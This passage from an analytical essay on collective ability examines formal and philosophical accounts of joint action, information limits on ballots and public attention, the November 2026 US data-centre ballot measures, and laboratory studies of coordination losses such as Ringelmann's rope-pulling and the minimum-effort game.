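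Real people may also do better than the criterion suggests. Hawke sets aside the possibility, which Schelling made famous, that everyone picks an option because it stands out. If the red buttons were much larger than the green ones, many pairs would probably match. Repeated attempts also help, since a pair who press at random ten times will match at least once in 99.9 per cent of cases. If they can see from the lamp that they matched, they can keep pressing the same buttons.

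Hawke's definition covers two people, and a simple extension of it fails with three. Ghaderi and colleagues give a criterion for groups of any size. Each member starts with all their plans and discards any that is worse than another, given their beliefs about the world and about which plans the others have kept. They repeat this until nobody can discard any more. The group is jointly able to reach the goal only if every combination of the remaining plans works. With the two buttons, neither person can discard a plan, and two of the four combinations fail, so the pair does not meet the criterion.

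Their examples show how irregular this kind of ability can be. In one, restated here with a coin, A sees how the coin landed. B does not, but knows that A did. A raises a hand or keeps it down, and B, who can see A, then chooses between the same two actions.

- **Strict goal.** On heads, only A's hand must be up. On tails, only B's must be. They can do this, because B sees what A does and does the opposite.
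- **Easier goal.** B's hand must be down on heads and up on tails, while A may do anything. They cannot do this, because B no longer knows whether A's raised hand means heads or tails.
- **Easiest goal.** The rules are the same, except that on tails two lowered hands also count. They can do this. On tails, A wins by keeping a hand down whatever B does, so B can keep a hand down every time.

The first relaxation removes the ability and the second restores it.

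### Who has to know

Whether a group has an ability can also depend on which of its members must know what to do. Jiang, Zhang and Perrussel (2015), in *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions*, illustrate this with a shell game. A shuffler puts a ball under one of two shells. One guesser sees where it goes but cannot choose a shell. The other has to choose but did not see. Neither can be sure of winning alone. Whether they can win as a pair depends on the kind of group knowledge that their ability requires:

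| What the ability requires | One guesser sees, the other chooses | One guesser sees and chooses, the other only watches |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge: they would know where the ball is if they pooled what they know | Can win | Can win |
| General knowledge: each of them knows | Cannot win | Cannot win |
| Common knowledge of where the ball is | Cannot win | Cannot win |

The last column shows Jiang and colleagues' main reason for rejecting the two stricter requirements. A guesser who both sees and chooses can win alone, but under those requirements the guesser and an uninformed partner together cannot. With distributed knowledge, adding members never reduces what a coalition can do.

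That is a good argument about the last column, where the informed guesser can simply act. In the other game, distributed knowledge gives the right answer only if the first guesser can tell the second where the ball is. Jiang and colleagues assume that members share their knowledge before they act. This is harmless for two people, who need to share only one bit, but for a large public it leaves out much of the coordination cost.

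Pooling information may not help if nobody has the missing fact. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, distinguish having a winning strategy, knowing that one exists, and knowing how to carry it out. In one of their examples, three people vote left or right and the majority decides. Two know they can reach their goal by voting together, but neither can tell which way to vote. In the same situation, a different pair knows how to win, because voting right works in every case they cannot rule out. Both pairs have two of the three votes, so the vote count alone does not show which pair has usable power.

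### Groups that cannot decide

Philosophers have theorised about social power since at least Goldman's *Toward a theory of social power* (1972), and more recent writers disagree about whether an unorganised crowd can have abilities at all. Collins, in *Abilities and Obligations*, argues that it can. Her definition covers groups such as humanity or the world's carbon emitters, which are not committed to forming a consistent set of beliefs and aims as a group. Such a group can produce an outcome if each member can play a part in some pattern of behaviour that would reliably produce it.

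Collins argues that a list of individual abilities does not fully describe what a group can do. The mob that stormed the Capitol was able to do so even though no single member could make the others act at the right time. A group's ability can also persist when its members' abilities change. If one person could no longer afford to fly but another became able to cut down trees, humanity could still make the planet uninhabitable. And the group's ability may give the simplest explanation of what happened, as when thousands of people wear a path through a forest without planning to.

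An obvious objection is that a volcano is "able" to erupt in much the same sense as a crowd is "able" to make a path. Collins replies that a crowd consists of agents and works through their intentional behaviour, so "able" marks a real difference between a path that people made and a gap that happened to grow.

On this view, humanity is able to have everyone who can touch their nose do so at four o'clock next Tuesday. The claim seems absurd only because nobody has a reason to do it. Collins suggests that nobody would doubt this ability if aliens threatened to destroy the planet unless it was done. She thinks it is important in politics not to let people claim they are unable to do something when they are only unwilling.

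But A and B are willing to press their buttons. By Collins's definition they are able to light the lamp, since each can play a part in red–red, so the definition does not distinguish people who won't act from people who cannot settle on a plan. It does exclude outcomes that depend on luck. Fifty philosophers at a conference are not able to hit fifty bull's eyes tonight, because even if they all throw at the target, some will almost certainly miss.

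The philosopher Felix Pinkert's stricter definition requires that exactly one pattern of action stand out and that each member believe their own part in it is necessary. A and B fail this test. Collins objects that the mob would fail it too, because it could have stormed the building in many ways. The cases differ because rioters can head for different doors without spoiling each other's plans, whereas if A chooses red, that spoils B's plan for green.

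Collins denies, however, that large unorganised groups can have obligations, because they cannot make decisions. If all eight billion humans separately decide to halt climate change, humanity as a group has still not decided anything. A debate may persuade people, but each still makes up their own mind. Conditional promises don't create a group decision either. A driver who resolves to turn left if the car in front does has not formed a decision-making group with the other driver. So humanity may be able to halt climate change without having a duty to do so, although each person may have duties of their own.

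This matters for control as well as for duty, because an unorganised public that cannot settle on anything has no collective goal for events to follow, however much it is able to bring about. Organisation may be a matter of degree, though. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) treat a group as one agent when doing so successfully predicts its behaviour, and compare on that basis how far different voting mechanisms turn voters into a collective agent.

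### Abilities that people have with one another

Albertzart (2025) argues in *Joint Abilities* that an unorganised crowd has no abilities of its own. An ability is something an agent can choose to exercise, and such a crowd is not an agent that can choose. It can cause things only in the way smoking can cause cancer, without choosing to.

Albertzart illustrates the problem with a crowd of hopeless darts players. If each has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the bull's eye, at least one player in a thousand-strong crowd will hit it in more than 99.99 per cent of cases. That is reliable enough to count as an ability on Collins's definition, but the hit comes from the number of throws, not from anything the players do together. Collins could accept this result, since she allows for abilities that nobody exercises deliberately, such as a market's ability to standardise the price of milk. Her definition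 then helps to explain outcomes but is a poor guide to whether people can choose them.

Albertzart treats a joint ability as a relation between people. If Hanno and Jane can dance a pas de deux, each has the ability to dance it with the other. Each ability belongs to one person but depends on the other being able and willing. If Jane breaks a leg or refuses, Hanno can no longer dance with her, though he keeps his general ability to dance with a suitable partner. Like Heitzig and Potham's measure, this account gives unwillingness a role that Collins wants to deny it.

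Albertzart also restricts joint abilities to joint actions, which most theories say require a shared goal and some awareness of one another's intentions. The most obvious objection is that this excludes the cases people care about most, such as ending poverty or limiting climate change. Albertzart replies that when people say what "we" can do, they are often referring to mere possibilities, or to what she calls iterated abilities, which are abilities to create further abilities. A violin teacher cannot give a pupil's recital but can teach the pupil to give it. Similarly, small groups of people may be able to organise a larger group into a body that can act.

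### Counting an unorganised public

Under Coalition Logic's definition, organisation adds nothing to a public's power. If a government bans meetings and cuts the phone lines, people keep the same power over it and the same joint capacity, as long as they can still perform the actions that would together remove it. These measures only widen the gap between that capacity and what people can control.

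Independent capacity does not solve this problem, although it allows no link between people's choices. Its formula takes the best pair of individual patterns and assumes that the two people have already found it. The lamp is the same channel as the stairwell light, with an independent capacity of 1 bit. To use that bit, one person can always press red while the other chooses whether to match, but A and B have no way to settle who takes which role. If both press at random, no information passes from their goal to the result, as with the coin-tossing voters.

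The ban would affect A and B's power under the criteria of Hawke and of Ghaderi and colleagues, which make power depend on what people can work out about one another. A and B would have no power over the lamp until they had a plan for lighting it and another for keeping it dark. But these criteria count only what people can guarantee. A pair who match 99 times in 100 because one button stands out would have no more power than a pair who match half the time, and a large public can guarantee almost nothing.

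Collins's definition allows for degrees, since a group is more able to produce an outcome the more reliably its members' behaviour would secure it. But a larger group has every ability of the smaller groups within it. In Collins's example, two journalists each know a different scandalous fact, and the two facts together would bring down the government. Any group that includes both journalists has the same ability. Among 20 people there are 262,144 such groups, so adding up the abilities of groups would count one power 262,144 times.

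A count based on Albertzart's relations would have a similar problem, because each participant has the ability to act with the others. If two people can lift a piano together, the count would include two abilities to lift the same piano. Albertzart accepts that her account gives everyone an endless list of joint abilities and replies that most of them have no practical importance. That is a fair answer for a theory of what abilities are, but anyone adding them up must still decide which ones matter. In a public that cannot yet act together, the abilities that matter most are those of the members who could organise the rest.

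## How coordination narrows the options a public can exercise

A public that acts as one can do larger things, but it has fewer different things to choose from. Eight neighbours who each paint their front door red or green can give their street 256 different looks. Once they agree that all the doors must match, only two looks are left. This loss would occur even if reaching an agreement took no time or effort.

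### Variety at each scale

*A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) describes this trade-off with a complexity profile, which shows how much variety a system has at each scale. Scale is roughly the number of members whose behaviour reflects the same piece of information. One neighbour's choice of colour for their own door has a scale of one, and a single choice that sets the colour of all eight doors has a scale of eight.

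To calculate the profile, treat the whole group as a single part and find its entropy. Then split it in two, and go on splitting one part at a time until everyone is alone. Let S(n) be the total of the parts' separate entropies when there are n parts, with S(0) = 0. The complexity at scale n is what the latest step adds:

C(n) = S(n) − S(n − 1)

C(1) is therefore the entropy of the whole group. Each later split raises the total by the mutual information between the two new parts, because both parts contain that information. The total therefore rises only if the split separates people whose choices are linked.

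Adding up every step leaves only the last total, in which each person stands alone. For a group of N people whose behaviours are x₁ to x_N, this gives the sum rule:

C(1) + C(2) + … + C(N) = H(x₁) + H(x₂) + … + H(x_N)

If each of the eight neighbours is equally likely to choose red or green, the profiles in bits are:

| How the neighbours organise | Scale 1 | Each of scales 2 to 4 | Each of scales 5 to 8 | Total |
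|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses alone | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| One bloc of four, and four who choose alone | 5 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Two blocs of four | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| One bloc of eight | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

*The Inherent Instability of Disordered Systems* (Bar-Yam, Lynch and Bar-Yam, 2018) gives a quicker way to count variety at each scale when each bloc is perfectly coordinated. A bloc adds its variety at every scale up to its own size. A bloc of four adds one bit at each of four scales, for a total of four bits, the same total its members had separately.

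The constant total is the sum of people's separate entropies, which they can use for many small choices or a few large ones. It doesn't measure what they can do together. The street with matching doors still scores 8, but it has only two possible looks, and the profile counts the one bit that distinguishes them eight times.

The sum rule also takes each person's own entropy as given, so it compares different ways of organising the same individual behaviour. But coordination can change that behaviour. If the neighbours agreed to paint every door red for good, each person's entropy would fall to zero, and so would the total. If working together gave each of them a new choice, such as whether to help build a shared playground, the total would rise.

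The way one splits the group changes the profile but not its total. For the two blocs of four, the table is based on early splits that each cut through both blocs. If the first split instead separates one bloc from the other, the profile has 2 bits at scale 1, none at scale 2 and 1 bit at each of scales 3 to 8. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam suggest cutting through people whose choices are closely linked, which gives the profile in the table. They also wanted their definition to satisfy the sum rule, and they accept that the trade-off between scales could take other forms. The exact trade-off therefore depends partly on the definition, but under any definition eight doors that must match have fewer possible looks than eight that need not match.

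### Variety and success

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's theorems concern variety and do not address its causes. Eight neighbours who choose their colours by tossing coins have the full 8 bits of variety at scale 1, just as voters who toss coins use nearly all their capacity without directing the outcome.

Under the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a system needs at least as many responses as there are situations that call for different ones. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam extend the law to every scale, proving that a system must be at least as complex as its environment at each scale to respond distinctly wherever it needs to. If two rooms need heating at different times, for example, their thermostats must be able to switch on separately. A system with too little variety at any scale will therefore fail somewhere, but one with enough variety can still fail by responding in the wrong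 way.

The law explains why no single form of organisation suits every problem. One national education policy will fail many towns if each has its own needs, while cities that set their own policies on international trade will lack the coordination that trade requires. The eight neighbours, with one yes-or-no choice each, would likewise be unable to deal with both their separate private problems and a flood that called for a joint response.

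People can divide their choices between scales. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe a hierarchy of seven people who each make three decisions. Suppose each decision is worth one bit. If everyone follows the leader on all three, the group has 3 bits at each of scales 1 to 7, or 21 in total. If they follow the leader on one decision and make the other two themselves, the group has 15 bits at scale 1 and 1 bit at each of scales 2 to 7, again 21 in total. In the second case, the leader can still move all seven people, but only between two positions instead of eight.

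A public that never coordinates has the opposite weakness. In a drought, for example, Bar-Yam and colleagues note that people acting separately cannot build the pipes to bring water from elsewhere. They also argue that an unorganised society cannot stop an organised group from arising within it, since removing the group would take coordinated action on the same scale. This argument depends on such a group being able to form, and on local conditions not varying so much that it falls apart. Where both are true, a public that keeps all its variety at the smallest scale may have to live with the plans of whoever organises first.

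### How many plans a signal can select

A second limit comes from the signal that people use to coordinate. Suppose the group's goal affects its members' actions only through a shared signal of k bits, and each member has a fixed response to each value of the signal. Each value then determines one joint plan, so the group can select at most 2^k plans, however many members it has. Letting members randomize their responses doesn't raise this limit, because each value then determines a single probability distribution over the members' joint actions.

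The same limit holds for control in bits. If G is the group's goal, S the signal and R the result, then

I(G;R) ≤ I(G;S) ≤ k

The first inequality holds because acting on a message cannot add information about the goal behind it. The second holds because a signal with 2^k possible values has at most k bits of entropy.

A million people with one yes-or-no choice each have 2^1,000,000 possible combinations of actions, a number with 301,030 digits. A ballot with ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible results. If the ballot is the only link between what these people want as a group and what they do, they can select at most 1,024 of those combinations. Adding a second million people would square the number of combinations, but the group could still select at most 1,024 of them. To be able to select any combination, the original million would need a million-bit signal, equivalent to a separate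 yes-or-no instruction for each person.

The limit applies to the number of plans, not their value, so it is compatible with the large gains from the first bits of cooperation. It also does not restrict how detailed a plan can be. In a referendum on a 300-page law, voters choose between two detailed futures, one with the law and one without it, but somebody else picked that text from a vast number of possible texts. If a committee chooses one of 1,024 drafts to put to the vote, the committee contributes 10 bits to the outcome and the electorate contributes one.

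### Local knowledge and delegation

People's actions can vary far more than the signal that coordinates them if they also respond to what they see around them. Suppose a town votes to make households clear the pavement whenever snow falls on their street. Their actions then depend on the weather on each street and can form an enormous number of patterns, but the vote supplied one bit, so the town as a group chose between only two rules.

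Local knowledge raises the limit on control only if it includes something about the group's goal. Let L stand for everything that members know privately. The bound becomes

I(G;R) ≤ k + I(G;L|S)

The extra term is the information members have about the goal beyond what the signal contains. The weather adds nothing to it, because snow gives no information about what the town wants. But suppose a country's goal is for every school to open at the hour its parents prefer. A national vote to let each school decide takes one bit, and parents supply the rest of the information because they know their own preferences.

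When an electorate delegates power by choosing among four candidates for mayor, its choice conveys at most 2 bits of information, and the winner can then issue thousands of detailed instructions. The town's actions become far more varied, but the added variety follows the voters' wishes only as far as the mayor knows and shares them. Consulting people more widely would help, but it would require more coordination than the election alone.

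A public of a million people can also divide itself into 1,000 towns of 1,000, each with its own ten-question ballot. The results can then carry 10,000 bits, compared with 10 for a single national ballot. Each town can still choose among only 1,024 plans, and no plan covers more than 1,000 people. If every combination of results is equally likely and everybody follows the results that apply to them, the sum rule gives the same total in both cases. The national ballot gives 10 bits at each of a million scales, and the town ballots give 10,000 bits at each of a thousand scales, so both total 10 million.

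### How many issues a public can attend to

A longer ballot would raise the limit only if people could pay attention to all the questions. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, argues that attention to public issues is zero-sum, so one issue gains it only at the expense of others. A US network newscast at the time had room for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* had room for about eight. Zhu argues that more news outlets would not solve the problem, because the audience would have no more time or mental capacity.

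Surveys that ask people for the single most important problem facing their country cannot show whether issues compete for public attention, because anyone who names the economy cannot also name crime. But Zhu also cites surveys that let people name as many issues as they liked, and on average they named four or five at most. To test for competition, Zhu tracked the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession through 48 weeks of polls and news in 1990 and 1991. Some of these issues drew attention from each other, while in other cases only one issue drew attention from the other. Zhu's model treats every gain in concern about one issue as a transfer from people concerned about another, so it partly assumes the competition it describes.

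A whole public can keep more issues in view than one person can. Camargo, John and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Volatility of the Political agenda*, measured this with the effective number of issues:

Effective number = 2^H

where H is the entropy of the answers people give when asked for the most important issue. Twelve issues with equal shares give an effective number of 12. If half the public names one issue and the rest divide evenly among eight others, the number is about 5.7, even though people mention nine issues.

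In British polls, the effective number of issues rose slowly from about 9 in 1993 to 11 or 12 in 2015, and in German polls it rose from about 9 in 2010 to around 12 in 2014. Camargo and colleagues conclude that public agendas exceed the five to nine items that psychologists traditionally thought a person could hold in mind. But the polls sorted answers into only 15 or 16 categories, so the measure could not have gone much higher, however many issues people had in mind.

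A broad agenda can also leave each issue with too few people. If a million citizens each work on one issue, and an issue needs 100,000 people to succeed, ten issues could succeed. But if the citizens spread themselves evenly over twelve issues, each gets about 83,000 people and none succeeds.

Sometimes one issue takes up much of the public's attention. The effective number of issues fell steeply in Germany in 2015, when migration became the dominant issue. The polling company Gallup found that 2014 was the first year since 2001 in which no single issue averaged at least 20 per cent of Americans' answers about the country's most important problem. In most of the years between, an issue such as the economy, terrorism or the Iraq War had crowded out others.

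A crisis can draw attention away from a problem without making people less worried about it. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (2026) reviews research on the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when discussion of climate change declined on Twitter and in the news. One of the studies found much stronger evidence for a limit on attention than for a limit on worry. When discussion fades, a shared worry may remain but stop being common knowledge, which makes it harder for people to act on it together.

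A widespread concern can also fail to become a priority when it is unevenly distributed. *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges* (2026) models two equally severe issues that compete for priority. People become concerned about one largely by listening to others, and about the other through direct experience. Listening concentrates concern within particular groups, while direct experience spreads it more evenly, so the issue people experience directly can take priority even when a majority worries about the other. Learning across groups can reverse this result. The model identifies a possible cause of neglect, but measuring how often it operates would require other evidence.

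The internet removes much of the limit on space, but audiences still have limited time. Partly for that reason, *Junk News Bubbles* (2020), which models the rise and fall of online topics, keeps a fixed limit on attention. The idea comes from the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, who added that people have only so much "surplus compassion" for problems that do not affect their own lives.

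### Attention in government

Governments have the same problem, and it is central to the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner's account of how policy changes. Specialised committees and agencies can work on many issues at once, mostly by making small adjustments, but a president or the leaders of a legislature can take up only a few at a time. When an issue reaches them, a large change becomes possible, especially if people have begun to see the issue differently. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* describes the resulting pattern, known as punctuated equilibrium, in which the same institutions make many small changes and a significant number of radical ones.

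Delegating to agencies lets a government process more information in total, but a public that wants a large change usually needs the attention of top officials, who can take up only a few issues at once. Zhu quotes an observation that politicians often prefer to deal with one problem at a time.

*Stability and change in the public's policy agenda* used nearly a million Americans' answers about the most important problem, collected between 1939 and 2015. It found that sharp jumps in people's priorities were larger and more frequent than jumps in institutions' agendas. A public may therefore have turned to other problems by the time its government is ready to act.

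Elections avoid some of this by having everyone consider the same questions on the same day, but a long ballot also strains attention. Many voters leave questions near the bottom blank, which political scientists call roll-off. Those who answer still settle the result, so the signal still has the same number of bits. But if 1,000 people vote on the first question and only 600 on the tenth, 301 people can decide the tenth, fewer than a third of those who voted on the first.

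### The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, several dozen American communities used ballots to coordinate on data centres, the buildings that house the computers behind AI and other online services. CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided with restriction in 40 of them, approving 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and rejecting 13 that favoured them, according to figures in Giella's *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (2026).

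Mahoney (2026) reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that 77 per cent of voters across all the measures rejected data-centre development. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news site Capital B. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door.

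A resident acting alone can do little about a large data centre, and may not know how many neighbours feel the same way. The ballot gave residents a date and a precise question, and the public count showed everyone where the majority stood. Where a measure was binding, it also spared residents most of the joint action, because town officials had a rule to apply. Residents did not have to picket a building site together or trust each other to keep turning up.

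Somebody first had to put each question on the ballot. Mahoney found that citizens, rather than elected officials, started more than half of the measures. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that a campaign called Conserve Ohio supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, all of which passed. A statewide vote takes far more work. Advocates of a statewide Ohio ban needed 413,488 valid signatures by 1 July to put that single yes-or-no question on the November ballot, according to MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation.

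The 41 questions had about 2.2 trillion possible combinations of results, but no public chose among them. Each community made its own choice, usually between two options, and the options differed from place to place. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists some of them:

- Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury in Ohio banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts of power.
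- Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua, also in Ohio, banned them outright.
- A community in Wisconsin required voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million.
- Several communities in Illinois and one in New Jersey answered advisory questions.
- Harwood rejected an extra review of industrial projects, including data centres.

The 40 restrictive results came from advisory votes, from which officials can learn what people want but which they are not obliged to follow. Mahoney therefore overstates the results by describing them as bans or as halts to all planned facilities. A yes-or-no question also leaves out conditions. Someone who would accept a data centre that paid for its own power lines could not say so on a ballot that offered only a ban.

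Even a binding vote may not affect a project that already has permission. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80 per cent of voters backed a charter amendment against data centres above 25 megawatts. The developer Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt data centre there, and it sued the city in federal court nine days after the vote. Prologis argues that the ban is unconstitutional and cannot apply to a project with permits (Nissley, 2026, *Developer sues Trenton over voter-approved data center ban*). The city issued a zoning certificate in December 2025, and Prologis says it has since spent more than $42 million (Giella). Lawyers for residents want the city to revoke the certificate. A court now has to decide whether the amendment applies to the Prologis project, which many residents had in mind when they voted.

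Timing had a similar effect in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, where the city had adopted new zoning rules in October. On 12 November, its planning commission voted 5–0 to approve a data centre despite residents' objections, because the developers had applied under the old rules.

Voters also did not fully control which questions they could answer. Shakur (2026) reports in *Ohio Supreme Court blocks Wilmington data center ballot measure* that the court blocked a measure to restrict data centres in Wilmington, and that residents promised to try again. People in Wilmington may have been as united as those in Trenton, but without the measure on the ballot they had no official way to act on their agreement in November.

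Some voters also used delegation. Residents of Piqua, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Removing officials can influence many later decisions that no ballot question covers, but the voters then depend on what the replacements do.

No town could decide how many data centres the country builds. A developer that meets a ban in one place can look for land in another. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned US capacity. Statewide limits depend on governors and legislatures. The governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned for a moratorium until the state passes laws on matters such as water and electricity, and the legislative session that could pass them ends in mid-2027.

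Many voters gave electricity bills as a reason for their opposition, but bills are largely a matter for state regulators. In Georgia, voters elect the five members of the Public Service Commission, and Democrats won control of it on the same day, after campaigns in which the effect of data centres on bills was a major issue. Georgians could choose the people who will decide how to share out those costs, but they did not vote on the division itself.

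## How much control tested groups lose

Losses are easier to judge in laboratory groups than in the data-centre votes, because researchers can find out what the members are capable of and compare that with what they do together. The losses range from a fifth of a group's strength to everything it could have gained by cooperating, and they depend at least as much on the task as on group size.

### Pulling and shouting

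In the 1880s, a French agricultural engineer named Ringelmann measured how hard people pulled alone and in groups. One person averaged 63 kg, three people pulled 160 kg and eight pulled 248 kg. Groups of three therefore reached 85 per cent of the sum of their members' separate pulls, and groups of eight only 49 per cent. Kravitz and Martin (1986), in *Ringelmann rediscovered*, explain that he mainly wanted to compare ways of moving loads. Ringelmann attributed the loss to poor coordination, though he knew motivation could matter too.

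According to Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979), in *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, the psychologist Ivan Steiner later showed that the loss was proportional to the number of links between group members. Three people have three links and eight have 28, and both groups lose between 9 and 10 kg per link. This fits the idea that each member has to coordinate with every other. But the rule can't hold for much larger groups, since at 9 kg per link, 15 people would pull with no force.

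Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, used pretend groups to separate poor coordination from reduced effort. They first tested 17 real groups of six male students, in a frame with footrests that kept people from slipping. Then they blindfolded 36 other men, one at a time, and led each to believe that up to five people were pulling behind him. These people were assistants who made sounds of exertion and swayed the rope without pulling it. Each man pulled alone, so any drop in force had to come from reduced effort.

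Latane and colleagues did the same with shouting. Six groups of six male students wore blindfolds, and headphones that played a recording of other people shouting. Sometimes they really shouted together, and sometimes one person shouted alone while believing that others had joined in. These are the results, as percentages of what the same number of people produced alone:

| Task | Two people | Three people | Six people |
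|---|---|---|---|
| Rope, real groups | 91 | 82 | 78 |
| Rope, pretend groups | 90 | 85 | 86 |
| Shouting, real groups | 66 | not tested | 36 |
| Shouting, pretend groups | 82 | not tested | 74 |

In rope pulling, reduced effort accounts for 14 of the 22 percentage points that groups of six lost. Latane and colleagues call this virtually all of the loss, which seems too strong. The real and pretend groups also contained different people. For shouting, Latane and colleagues attribute the loss about equally to reduced effort and coordination, but in groups of six, coordination accounted for 38 of the 64 points lost.

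Much of that "lost coordination" is probably a physical effect. People's voices are out of step, so their sound waves partly cancel, like the unlinked pushes on the raft. When n equally loud, unrelated sounds combine, the sound pressure grows with √n instead of n. Two people shouting as loudly as they can would therefore reach 71 per cent of their summed pressure, four 50 per cent, and six 41 per cent.

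In an earlier experiment, Latane and colleagues had eight groups of six people clap and shout in full view of one another. People performing in pairs produced 71 per cent of the sum of their individual outputs, falling to 51 per cent in fours and 40 per cent in sixes. Lack of effort may have caused almost none of this loss. Discussion would not have helped them line up their sound waves, so they could never have reached that sum.

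The pretend groups show that people try less hard when they think others are helping. Shepperd's review of later research lists similar findings for tasks such as swimming in a relay race. One explanation is that people free ride on a shared reward. Latane and colleagues suggest that people would work equally hard in groups of any size if someone could measure and reward each person's contribution.

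It is unclear how much each person's effort would fall in a large population. Latane and colleagues fitted a formula in which each person's effort is proportional to n^−0.14, where n is the group size. For a million people, this gives 14 per cent of the effort each would make alone, but the formula is based on data from people shouting alone and in pretend groups of two and six. In rope-pulling experiments, Ingham and colleagues found no further drop after the third person.

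### The weakest link

Pulling a rope badly still moves it a little. In other tasks, one person can cancel everyone else's work. In 1990 the economists John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment on such a task, now known as the minimum-effort game. Each person chooses a whole number from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and a higher number stands for more effort. The payment in dollars is

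Payment = 0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number)

Each person earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and 70 cents if everyone chooses 1, but someone who chooses 7 while another person chooses 1 earns only 10 cents. The game is a pure assurance problem because no one gains by free riding. A person who chooses one below the others saves 10 cents of effort but loses 20 cents of reward.

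Van Huyck and colleagues tested seven groups of 14 to 16 people. After the third round, the lowest choice in every group was 1. Among 14 pairs who kept the same partner, 12 reached 7. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, combined these results with those of similar experiments:

| Group size | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 in round five | Lowest choice was 1 in round five |
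|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The payments help to explain the sharp fall. Suppose people consider only 7 and 1. Choosing 7 is then worthwhile if there is at least an even chance that everyone else will choose it too. As with the ten keyholders, a larger group requires more confidence in each person, from 50 per cent in a pair to about 95 per cent in a group of 15.

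Devetag and Ortmann (2006) point out in *When and Why?*, a review of these experiments, that even pairs managed to coordinate only when they kept the same partner. Van Huyck and colleagues also removed the cost of choosing a high number. Large groups quickly moved to 7, but their choices collapsed again when the cost returned, even though they had just seen one another succeed.

Summed individual capacity would be a poor guide to what these groups can control together. If the outcome is the lowest number anyone chooses, it can take seven values, so joint capacity is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, for a group of any size. When everyone in a group of 15 chooses 7, each member alone could set the outcome to any of the seven values, so each has 2.81 bits and the sum is 42. When two people choose 1, nobody can raise the lowest number alone, so every member has zero bits and the sum is zero, even though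 the group together can still produce all seven outcomes.

### What helps large groups

Weber tested whether the way firms grow explains why large firms can coordinate when large laboratory groups almost never do. In all five groups that started with 12 people, the lowest choice fell to 1. Other groups started as pairs and grew slowly to 12 members, nearly always adding one person at a time. In nine of these groups, newcomers could see the results of every earlier round, and everyone knew this.

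Three of the nine groups kept their lowest choice at 7 as they grew to 12 people. In another three, it had fallen to 1 by the time the twelfth person joined, and the other three were in between. The newcomers' knowledge seems to have been essential, because in three groups whose newcomers lacked it, the lowest choice fell to 1 by the time they had eight members.

This shows that a large group can maintain an agreement it probably could not have reached from scratch. The evidence that growth helps on average is weaker. When Weber treated each group as one observation, the difference between the nine grown groups and the five that started large was only marginally significant (p = 0.1).

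Members of one group came to expect the lowest choice to fall by one whenever somebody joined, and some lowered their own choices in advance. In a related experiment, four people acting as managers decided how fast to add members. All four went too fast at first and saw the lowest choice drop. Two started again more slowly and built groups of 12 that coordinated on 6 and 7.

Talking helps too, though not always enough. Devetag and Ortmann describe experiments in which people could announce, at no cost, which number they intended to choose. Groups then moved to high numbers more quickly and often started there. In other experiments, people had to pay to take part, and coordination failure disappeared. This is probably because nobody would pay a fee and then choose a number that guaranteed a loss, so participants could expect each other to choose high numbers.

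Weber notes that large groups still struggled in some experiments that allowed communication. In one from 2001, a randomly chosen leader urged the group to choose a high number. Small groups did well and large ones did badly, and people tended to credit or blame the leader for a result that depended mostly on group size.

Making dependence run in one direction can improve coordination more than a speech can. Suppose six people stand in a fixed order, and each person's pay depends only on their own choice and the choices of those ahead of them. The first person's pay doesn't depend on anyone else, so they should choose 7. The second can rely on the first to do so, the third can rely on both, and so on. When groups of six students in Sydney played this version, their choices averaged 6.72 by the tenth round. In other groups, the only difference was that the first person's pay also depended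 on the last person's choice, and the average was only 2.08.

This is encouraging for firms, which can often arrange work in such a chain. It is less helpful to a public that must act all at once, as when each protester's safety depends on the others turning up.

Groups can also solve the problem by choosing their members or making rules. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, let people leave groups and let groups merge. Large groups with high effort came to prevail in most of the experimental communities. Caparrós, Blanco and Finus, in *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, found that even weak institutions, which needed unanimity to form and to make decisions, raised effort substantially. Voluntary membership is less useful to citizens, because they mostly cannot leave their country or exclude a reluctant neighbour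 from it.

### Networks with no overall view

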